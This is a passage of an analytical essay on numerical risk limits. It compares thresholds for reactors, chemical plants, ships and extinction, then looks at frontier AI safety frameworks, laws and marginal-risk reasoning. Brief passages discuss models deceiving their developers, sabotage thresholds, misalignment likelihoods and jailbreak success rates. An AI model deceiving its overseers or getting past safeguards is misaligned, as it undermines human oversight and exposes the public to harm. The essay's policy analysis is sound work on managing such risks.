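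The launch limit looks much looser after the same conversion. If a busy spaceport has 100 launches a year and each exposes the same neighbor to the maximum risk of 1 in a million, that neighbor's yearly risk is 1 in 10,000. The goal for someone living near a US reactor is 0.1 percent of the background risk of accidental death. That background risk is usually taken as 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal is 1 in 2 million a year. The spaceport's neighbor may therefore face 200 times as much risk as the reactor's neighbor. The real gap is smaller, because the launch limit also counts serious injuries and debris would rarely threaten the same house equally every time, but it probably doesn't disappear.

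Limits on chemical plants also differ from one country to another. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) compares limits across industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency. The highest yearly risk that a plant may impose on a member of the public is 1 in 10,000 in Britain, 1 in 100,000 in Flanders and Hong Kong, and 1 in a million in the Netherlands. British plants must also make risks as low as reasonably practicable (the ALARP test), so many of them have to be much safer than the limit. The Dutch limit is even stricter in practice because it is calculated for a hypothetical person who never leaves the spot. A resident who is away half the time faces half the risk.

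People who take risks for their work get less protection. Britain tolerates a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 1,000 for workers. An astronaut who flew one mission a year at NASA's limit would face almost four times that risk. MIRI puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches at nearly 1 percent.

Limits on a single machine also don't cap the total risk. If 100 reactors each ran exactly at the US limit for core damage, one of them would damage its core about once a century. European air traffic control instead has a target for the total number of accidents it causes, which must not rise however many planes are flying. European railways only have to keep the risk per kilometer from rising, so if traffic doubles, they are allowed twice as many deaths. Spouge and Skjong call the air traffic target very demanding, because collisions tend to increase with the square of the traffic. Twice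 as many flights would mean about four times as many collisions if controllers changed nothing.

### Limits on large accidents

Limits on individual risk treat the slow leak at the chemical plant in the earlier example the same as the tank with a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of killing all 1,000 neighbors. Regulators who want to treat the two differently can use an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people, for each value of N. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that kills 10 people, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that kills 1,000. The frequency of accidents with at least 10 deaths is the sum of the two, 0.00101 a year. For any larger number of deaths up to 1,000, only the explosion counts, so the frequency is 0.00001. The plant complies if its curve stays below the regulator's limit for every value of N.

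The limit is usually a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and its slope determines how much stricter it gets for larger accidents. Hong Kong's limit for hazardous plants is 0.001 ÷ N a year, where N is the number of deaths. This line has a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely. A plant whose only possible accident kills 10 people may have it once in 10,000 years, and one whose only possible accident kills 1,000 may have it once in a million years. At those rates, both plants average 0.001 deaths a year.

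The Dutch limit on the yearly chance of an accident that kills N people is 0.001 ÷ N². This has a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. The rule allows a plant that could kill 10 people one such accident in 100,000 years, an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. It allows a plant that could kill 1,000 people one such accident in a billion years, an average of 0.000001 deaths a year. The rule therefore treats each death in the larger accident as 100 times as bad as a death in the smaller one.

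These are some of the maximum frequencies in Spouge, Skjong and Olufsen (2015), in *Risk Acceptance and Cost Benefit Criteria Applied in the Maritime Industry*, worked out for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people:

| Activity | Formula | Limit for 1,000 deaths, per year | Would the tank comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger ferries that carry vehicles | 0.1 ÷ N | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Road tunnels, Czech Republic | 0.1 ÷ N | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
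| Oil tankers | 0.02 ÷ N | 1 in 50,000 | No |
| Hazardous plants, Hong Kong | 0.001 ÷ N | 1 in 1 million | No |
| Road tunnels, Denmark | 0.4 ÷ N² | 1 in 2.5 million | No |
| Hazardous plants, Flanders | 0.01 ÷ N² | 1 in 100 million | No |
| Hazardous plants, Netherlands | 0.001 ÷ N² | 1 in 1 billion | No |

The tank would comply with the ferry rule but exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 50,000. The Czech limit for hazardous facilities such as chemical plants is even stricter, allowing an accident with 1,000 deaths a frequency of at most 1 in 10 billion a year. The Czech limit for road tunnels is 1 in 10,000 a year, a million times higher. These are the lowest and highest limits for 1,000 deaths in a survey by Flamberg and colleagues, cited in *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024). Regulators also set a frequency they regard as broadly acceptable, below which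 they require nothing more, and it is generally about 100 times lower than these maximums.

Some of the difference between these limits makes sense, because drivers choose to use a tunnel and benefit from it, while a plant's neighbors may get nothing. But the Hong Kong, Flemish and Dutch limits differ by a factor of 1,000 even though they all apply to the same kind of plant.

### Where the numbers came from

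According to Spouge and Skjong, most of these limits came from expert judgment and political compromise, and parts of them can seem arbitrary. The limits often followed a disaster. Behrens and Özcan note that the US introduced safety guidelines for federal dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. *Societal Risk Criteria And Pipelines* (Schork, Lutostansky and Auvil, 2012) traces discussion of limits on large industrial accidents to the 1970s as well, led by the Dutch and British governments.

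Other industries then copied the nuclear limits. HSE, the British safety regulator, first published its framework of upper and lower risk limits for nuclear power stations in the 1980s, and later extended it to all risks at work. London Underground and the shipping industry use the same limits on individual risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes the risk limits for nuclear energy as the precedent against which people still judge other safety-critical systems.

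Copying another industry's limit on individual risk is reasonable, because a person has as much to lose on a ship as near a reactor. Copying an F-N limit makes much less sense, because a large activity can kill more people than a small one and usually does more good too. Dutch authorities discovered this when they applied their limit for industrial plants to the people living around Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which greatly exceeded it. Spouge and Skjong conclude that the limit was unsuitable for the airport, rather than that the airport was too dangerous. They are probably right about the airport, but officials who drop a limit whenever something valuable exceeds it are really weighing risks against benefits, and it would be better if they did so openly.

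An F-N limit can allow more deaths when the same number of passengers is spread across more ships. Suppose each ship has to meet a limit with a slope of −2, under which an accident with 1,000 deaths may happen once in 10,000 years. An accident with 3,000 deaths may then happen only once in 90,000 years. The limit therefore allows one ship carrying 3,000 people an average of 0.033 deaths a year, but it allows three ships carrying 1,000 people each a total of 0.3 deaths a year, nine times as many.

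Shipping is the main industry that derives its F-N limits instead of borrowing them. Norway proposed the method to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, in 2000. It assumes that ships may cause as many deaths, for the money they earn, as the rest of the economy does:

1. Divide the number of people who die at work in the whole economy by the value of everything the economy produces. Suppose this gives one death per $1 billion.
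2. Multiply by what one ship earns in a year. A tanker that earns $10 million may then cause an average of 0.01 deaths a year.
3. Spread those deaths over accidents of different sizes, along a line with a slope of −1. If the tanker has a crew of 20, the average number of deaths is the height of the line at one death, multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/20, which is about 3.6. The height at one death is therefore 0.01 ÷ 3.6, or about 0.0028 a year.
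4. Set the maximum ten times higher and the negligible level ten times lower. This gives a maximum of 0.028 ÷ N and a negligible level of 0.00028 ÷ N.

The actual limits for tankers are similar, at 0.02 ÷ N and 0.0002 ÷ N. For passenger ships, the first step uses air travel deaths and ticket sales.

The method lets a ship that does more business carry more risk, so the owner gains nothing by splitting one ship into three. But it assumes, much as Starr did, that the economy's current death rate is the right one. If other employers are careless, the method lets shipowners be careless too. It also ignores how much it would cost a shipowner to prevent the deaths, although shipping rules make up for that by requiring risks between the two lines to be as low as reasonably practicable.

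A British committee on dangerous substances had tried something similar in 1991. It set a scrutiny level for ports that rose with the tonnage of dangerous cargo they handled, and every British port was below its level. The committee saw no fundamental limit on the risk to the country as a whole, as long as the benefits were large and the danger did not fall too heavily on particular people or places.

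Spouge and Skjong find that no F-N limit is widely accepted and that regulators have been moving away from them. Many of these limits exist on paper but have little effect in practice. Even for shipping, where they think the method is better than elsewhere, they recommend using the limits as a guide to where further safety measures might be worth their cost, rather than as proof that a ship is unacceptable.

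### Stretching the limits to extinction

Most of these rules stop far short of the worst disasters that people fear from AI. The Hong Kong, Flemish and Czech tunnel limits stop at 1,000 deaths. *Affirmative safety* describes an international standard for electronic safety systems that puts every accident with more than one death in its top category, "catastrophic", so a crash that kills two people falls in the same category as human extinction. The standard classes anything less likely than 1 in 10 million a year as "incredible".

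The Dutch rule for nuclear plants has no upper end, so it can at least be stretched. It says that an accident killing 10N people may have a yearly chance of at most 1 in 100,000 divided by N². For 10 deaths, N is 1 and the limit is 1 in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is 1 in a billion, the same as for Dutch chemical plants. For all 8 billion people alive, N is 800 million:

0.00001 ÷ 800,000,000² ≈ 1.6 in 10²³ a year.

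An event with that yearly chance would happen about once in four trillion times the age of the universe. Dividing by N instead of N² gives a limit of 0.00001 ÷ 800,000,000, or 1 in 80 trillion a year. The two slopes give limits that differ by a factor of 100 for 1,000 deaths and 800 million for extinction.

An individual limit gives a different answer. A limit that allows an activity to impose a 1 in a million yearly risk of death on each person also allows a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone.

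| Basis for the limit | Yearly chance of extinction it would allow | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British individual limit, unacceptable level | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British individual limit, broadly acceptable level | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| Shipping's method, for an industry earning $1 trillion a year | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 |
| Dutch nuclear rule with a slope of −1 | 1 in 80 trillion | 0.0001 |
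| Dutch nuclear rule as written, slope of −2 | 1.6 in 10²³ | About 1 in 8 trillion |

The shipping row again assumes that there is one death per $1 billion and that extinction is the industry's only danger. It also leaves out the tenfold margin in the method's last step.

These figures show how little the existing rules can settle. The F-N limits are so strict partly because the regulators who wrote them had a single plant in mind. Keeping the average at 0.0001 deaths a year is reasonable for a plant that serves one region, but the same figure doesn't account for nearly all of the benefit of something that all of humanity might use. Nobody could show that any new technology met the limit of 1.6 in 10²³. The asteroid risk that Wolff cites, a 1 in 250,000 yearly chance of 1.5 billion deaths, is already about nine million billion times the Dutch line.

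The individual limits err in the other direction because they come from hazards that threaten a small part of the population. A country can have many such hazards without losing many people. HSE chose its limits for people near a factory or a power station, not for a risk that everyone in the world would bear at once.

At least one person has set a limit on the risk of extinction. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. MIRI recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, his limit amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, close to the number that a 1 in a million individual limit would allow each year today. Compton was accepting the risk once, in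 a war he feared losing to Germany, so his number is not a precedent for running the same risk every year in peacetime.

### Should a death count for more when many people die together?

Catastrophe aversion means treating 1,000 deaths in one accident as worse than 1,000 deaths in separate accidents. The Dutch rule includes a lot of it. Many people take this aversion for granted, but the British rail surveys found little public support for it.

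SCE, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E's *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026), which the four California utilities wrote for the state commission that regulates them, argues that American aviation and nuclear regulators aim specifically to avoid catastrophes instead of managing the average loss. The utilities have an interest in this conclusion, because it would help them justify spending that their customers pay for. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that these regulators care more about a death in a large accident than about any other death. A regulator who counted every death equally would still work hard to prevent plane crashes, since one crash can kill hundreds of people.

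A better argument is that disasters do harm beyond the deaths. An explosion that kills 1,000 people in one town may overwhelm the hospital, close the main employer and leave children without any relatives nearby, while 1,000 separate accidents around the country would cause much less of this harm. But an analyst can estimate these additional harms and add them to the deaths. The harms are no reason to think that the right adjustment between accidents with 10 deaths and accidents with 1,000 is exactly a hundredfold.

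In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff made the related objection that no formula based on the number of deaths can predict how much an accident will matter to society, because people also treat accidents as signals about a technology's risks. A train crash that kills many people may change little, because people already know the risks of trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, yet it led to much stricter regulation and helped turn the public against nuclear power, because people took it as a sign that experts did not understand the technology. On this view, an F-N limit is too strict for large accidents with familiar causes and too lenient for small accidents that reveal an unknown danger.

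Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in 1980. Suppose a dangerous job would give one worker a 20 percent chance of dying. Two workers could instead share it, with an independent 10 percent chance each:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker does it all | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Two workers share it | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

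Sharing a risk between two people is fairer, but it creates a chance that both will die. Someone who wants above all to avoid multiple deaths must prefer to put the whole risk on one person. Keeney showed more generally that anyone who prefers to spread independent risks evenly, and who judges outcomes by the number of deaths, must prefer a small chance of many deaths to the certainty of a few.

The proof depends on the risks being independent. If the two workers draw lots and the loser does the whole job, each starts with a 10 percent chance of dying, but they can't both die. So a government can sometimes distribute risk fairly and avoid catastrophes, though often it can't, because real hazards are rarely assigned by lottery.

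Preventing large accidents can also lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a plant has a 1 in a million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Under the Dutch rule, the owner must make that accident 1,000 times less likely, which saves just under 0.001 lives a year, or about one life per thousand years. If the money would otherwise have gone into guards on machines that kill one worker every ten years, and the guards would have halved that risk, they would have saved 50 lives over the same period. Spouge and Skjong cite theoretical work by Evans and Verlander, which found that F-N limits tend to lead to more deaths than choosing the measures whose benefits exceed their costs.

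In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich reviewed the theory and the surveys and found surprisingly little support for catastrophe aversion, which means giving deaths more weight when many happen at once. For accidents that kill hundreds or thousands of people, the case against it seems stronger. Regulators should count each death equally and add their best estimate of the disaster's other harms.

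Building standards seem to do roughly this, or even less. According to *upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk*, an online collection of safety standards, the European code aims for a yearly chance of structural failure of about 1 in 800,000 for houses and offices and 1 in 10 million for grandstands and concert halls. A concert hall must therefore be about 13 times as reliable, but if it holds 100 times as many people as an ordinary building, the code still allows more expected deaths in the hall.

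### Extinction and future generations

Extinction differs from other disasters because nobody is left to recover from it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and humanity might last for millions of years.

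Fairness between people alive today is no reason to treat extinction as special. A 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone exposes each person to the same risk as the certain death of 8,000 randomly chosen people a year, and the expected number of deaths is also the same. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse must care about something else, most obviously the loss of future generations.

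How much stricter this makes the limit depends on how one counts people who don't exist yet. Suppose the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years, so that 100 million are born every year. If humanity would otherwise survive for another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, extinction would prevent 100 trillion births. A limit that keeps the expected loss at 8,000 lives a year would then look like this:

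| How future lives count | Future lives added to the 8 billion | Yearly chance of extinction allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 in 1 million |
| Discounted at 3 percent a year | 3.3 billion | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Discounted at 0.1 percent a year | 100 billion | 1 in 13.5 million |
| Equally, for a million years | 100 trillion | 1 in 12.5 billion |

At the 3 percent rate that seemed reasonable for cancer deaths a few decades away, all of future humanity counts for less than half as much as the people alive now. That rate is based on investment returns, which are no guide to the value of a life 10,000 years from now. The 0.1 percent row is about right for someone who values earlier and later lives equally but thinks other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ending humanity.

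Some philosophers would count only the top row, because they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who are never born don't miss anything. This view avoids the enormous numbers, but it also implies that preventing all future people from existing isn't bad for them, even if their lives would have been very happy. Many people find that hard to accept. Even on this view, people who die in an extinction lose more than their own lives, since most of them hope that their children, their work or their country will outlast them.

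It seems reasonable to give future generations some weight, and even a small weight can matter a lot. Counting each of the 100 trillion future people as one-thousandth of a present life adds the equivalent of 100 billion present lives to the loss, as much as the 0.1 percent discount rate does, and makes the limit 13.5 times stricter.

But this is a reason for a separate limit on extinction, not for a steeper F-N curve. A disaster that kills 1,000 people, or even a million, leaves almost all of humanity's future intact. The extra loss arises only if a disaster is so large that humanity might never recover. We can't tell how large that is from a straight line drawn through chemical plant accidents.

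## What limits have governments and companies set for frontier AI?

The main laws and company policies on frontier AI describe the disasters developers should prevent and the capabilities that might lead to them. None sets a probability of disaster above which a developer must hold a model back.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to say when the risk from their models would be too high. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. According to the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them, and to explain how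 it had chosen those thresholds. If it could not keep a model's risk below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

A company can keep this promise without estimating a risk. The text allows thresholds based on a model's capabilities, its safeguards or how people use it, as long as someone can tell whether the model has crossed them.

The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025. Ten of them had signed in Seoul, so six of the original signatories still had no published framework. None of the twelve documented how it had chosen its tolerable level of risk, although the signatories had promised to explain their thresholds.

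### What the companies wrote

Anthropic used to promise to keep risk at an acceptable level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

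The company dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the reason: if one developer pauses while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says that the company can't commit to the industry-wide part alone. That part has four capability thresholds:

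| A model can... | The developer should then make a strong argument that... |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Well-funded groups won't become significantly more likely to cause such harm either |
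| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | It won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Neither users, including states, nor company insiders will become significantly more able to cause catastrophic harm, and the model is unlikely to cause it by itself |

Much here depends on how reviewers interpret "significantly". Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 without a model and 1 in 800 with it. The relative increase is a quarter, which sounds significant, but the absolute increase is only 1 in 4,000, which may not. The model adds 250 expected deaths a year, and two honest reviewers could disagree about whether it passes.

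Anthropic is most precise about the speed of research. It considers the last threshold met if AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if using AI to do AI research plausibly doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would normally each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain overall, the doubled rate would produce an 81-fold gain.

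In November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

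Once Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold, or will soon, its policy commits it to delay in only two situations. It must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither condition applies in a close race with careless rivals. The company can still choose to stop, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

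OpenAI uses two levels of capability, High and Critical. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) explains that High capabilities make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, while Critical capabilities create new ones. In the version of OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues evaluated, severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI commits to halting development at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, but doesn't say what probability of severe harm it would accept.

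OpenAI's framework also sets a threshold for the speed of research, which is much higher than Anthropic's. It is reached when a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. If AI tripled the rate of progress, Anthropic would be well past its threshold and OpenAI well short of its own, though this comparison is rough because their baselines differ somewhat. Neither company shows that its number corresponds to a particular level of risk.

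According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind says its "critical capability levels" mark a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". For the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, the company calls its levels exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk.

Companies also use words instead of numbers when they report on particular models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has headings that call hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is 1 in 250. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000. Both readings are reasonable, but few regulators in other industries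 would treat the two risks as equivalent.

### What the law leaves to developers

Governments have mostly made companies write down their own limits. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Developers can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under the Code, each developer defines and justifies its own criteria for accepting each systemic risk, usually as tiers of capability. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. So one developer could tolerate a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and another 1 in a million, and both could comply if the EU's AI Office accepted their reasons.

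The Code does require developers to estimate risks using "state of the art" methods. But experts don't agree on what these are, and the Code doesn't define them, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

California's 2025 law SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing such risks, but it doesn't limit how large a risk they may take.

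New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version also prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. This comes closer to a limit on risk, but leaves a court to decide what is unreasonable. The governor signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

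The texts differ a great deal in what they count as a catastrophe:

| Text | Harm that counts |
|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
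| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | The most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilization of global systems |

An attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. Ten separate attacks that killed 30 people each, 300 in total, would not meet even California's definition unless they did enough damage.

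None of these definitions is a risk threshold, because each covers only severity. In terms of an F-N curve, they specify or loosely indicate a value of N but give no frequency.

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to manage severe risks "as appropriate" is harder to break than a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 100,000.

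### What outside reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organization SaferAI, scored the twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to the immaturity of the science.

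The companies' frameworks were especially weak at defining how much risk is tolerable. Every company scored below 25 percent on this, and none stated a tolerance that combined a probability with a severity. No company showed that its required safeguards would keep a model's risk within the level it tolerated.

The percentages deserve some skepticism. SaferAI's staff took the criteria largely from a risk management framework that some of them had helped to write, so a low score partly reflects how far a policy departs from their own approach. They also scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The study predates Anthropic's rewrite, so the 34 percent applies to its earlier policy. But the finding that none of the documents contained a probability doesn't depend on the scoring, and anyone can check it.

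An earlier review, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reached the same conclusion about the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in place as of March 2025. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote it for MIRI, though the views are their own. None of the five companies stated how much residual risk (the risk left after all safeguards) it considered acceptable, and none described a process for estimating that risk.

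Collman and colleagues object most to how the companies treat unforeseen risks. A framework typically lists the foreseeable routes to disaster and sets out safeguards against each. Suppose a company has identified five routes and reduced each to a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance. It might report a total of 1 in 20,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster by a route nobody thought of, the true total is about 1 in 950, and the company's figure leaves out almost all of it. Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the unforeseen risk too, even if the estimate is a guess.

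Companies may avoid putting numbers on risk partly because honest numbers would alarm investors and politicians. A more innocent explanation is that the people writing the frameworks also don't trust any number they could produce. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. But if a company can't estimate a model's risk, it releases the model without knowing that the risk is acceptable.

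Under established safety standards, an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyzes the risk, then compares the two (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Anthropic publishes capability thresholds in advance, but its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks after they have seen the assessment. They may well decide wisely, but people who have just spent a fortune on training a model are badly placed to choose how much risk to accept.

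### Proposals for a number

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for numerical limits on AI risk by comparing AI with nuclear power. A nuclear operator has to show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely before it may run a reactor. Russell argues that AI developers should have to meet a stricter standard if their system could kill everyone, which a meltdown can't do.

The argument from nuclear safety supports a strict limit on extinction risk but doesn't determine which one. The American limit for a large release of radioactivity is 1 in a million a year. Applied unchanged to extinction, it would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year, counting only people alive today. Allowing no more than one expected death a year would require a limit of 1 in 8 billion, which is 8,000 times stricter.

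Others think the comparison is misleading. Britain's AI Security Institute and the OECD held a meeting of experts at the 2025 summit in France. According to an account on the OECD's AI website, participants objected that frontier AI is new and keeps changing, so there is little record of past accidents, and that it is general-purpose, so nobody can list all its possible uses. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss limits for it.

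Jackson and colleagues describe how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure. Its analysts broke the failure down into smaller ones, such as faulty parts and human errors, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. They could do this without a history of meltdowns, but they needed to know roughly how often the smaller failures happen and how one leads to another.

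For some AI risks, that is at least partly possible. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen has to get past a model's safeguards, follow its instructions, obtain materials and avoid the police, and researchers can study each of these steps. The risk that a model deceives its developers is much harder to analyze this way, because nobody has a list of the parts that would have to fail. The objection to the nuclear analogy is therefore stronger for loss of control than for misuse, and a government could reasonably start with numerical limits on misuse.

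A numerical risk threshold would also change what a company has to show about its safeguards. If a developer may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack, and its model would add 1 in 100 without safeguards, the safeguards have to stop 99 percent of would-be attackers. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company had set a measurable target such as a success rate below 1 percent for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions).

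But a 1 percent success rate per attempt would be far too high in this case. An attacker who can try 50 times, with an independent 1 percent chance each time, has about a 40 percent chance of getting through. To stop 99 percent of such attackers, the success rate would have to be about 1 in 5,000 attempts. A developer that starts by promising "robust" safeguards, rather than by setting a limit on risk, doesn't have to do this calculation and could allow a success rate 50 times too high without noticing.

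### Marginal risk

Several companies judge their models partly by what other companies have already released. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities and protected them less well, because the "incremental increase in risk" from Anthropic's own models would then be small. Meta counted a model as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

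Measuring marginal risk makes sense when the baseline is the world without AI. If people can find the same information in a library, a model that repeats it does little harm. This approach becomes a problem when the baseline includes other AI models.

Suppose two companies offer models that would help terrorists equally well, and a group needs only one of them. With both models available, the chance of an attack is 2 percent a year. If either company withdrew its model, the group would use the other, and the chance would stay the same. If both companies withdrew theirs, it would be zero. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though the two together cause the whole 2 percent.

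Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a rule lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points above the level existing models have already created. If five companies each release two models a year, that chance could rise by up to 1 percentage point after one year and 3 after three years, even though every company obeys the rule. A company could also split a larger increase across several releases.

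Anthropic defends marginal reasoning on the grounds that a company acting alone may achieve nothing by stopping. This is correct in the example with two companies, where whichever one withdraws loses its customers and saves nobody. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single company that can't influence anyone else, but it fails as a rule for an industry, because the companies could remove the whole danger by acting together and the rule doesn't require them to.

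Anthropic also thinks it influences other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy Anthropic's good practices, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic. He calls these effects very strong. If he is right, rivals would presumably also notice if Anthropic relaxed its safeguards, and Anthropic can't treat the risk they create as fixed. Yet its current policy defines marginal risk analysis by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

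The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to rely on this argument without saying so. The company promises to report the absolute risk of its models as well, and to say when that risk is significant. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must describe how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to promote regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. These measures encourage candor, but none of them sets a limit on total risk.

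Conditional promises don't cap risk. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safety if all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If every company adopted the same clause, they could all be safe, each matching the others, but they could also all be unsafe without breaking a promise, because no company's condition would be met.

A fixed baseline would prevent the gradual climb. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new biological weapons, which depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a team would otherwise have needed in, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so progress by rivals can't loosen the test. A regulator could similarly cap the total risk from all developers, as European air traffic control does for accidents. With a cap of 1 in 10,000 a year and five equal developers, each would get 1 in 50,000, assuming that their risks add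 up. Somebody would then have to decide whether a new company gets a share and who gives one up, which is probably one reason no developer has proposed such a cap.

### A proposed federal law

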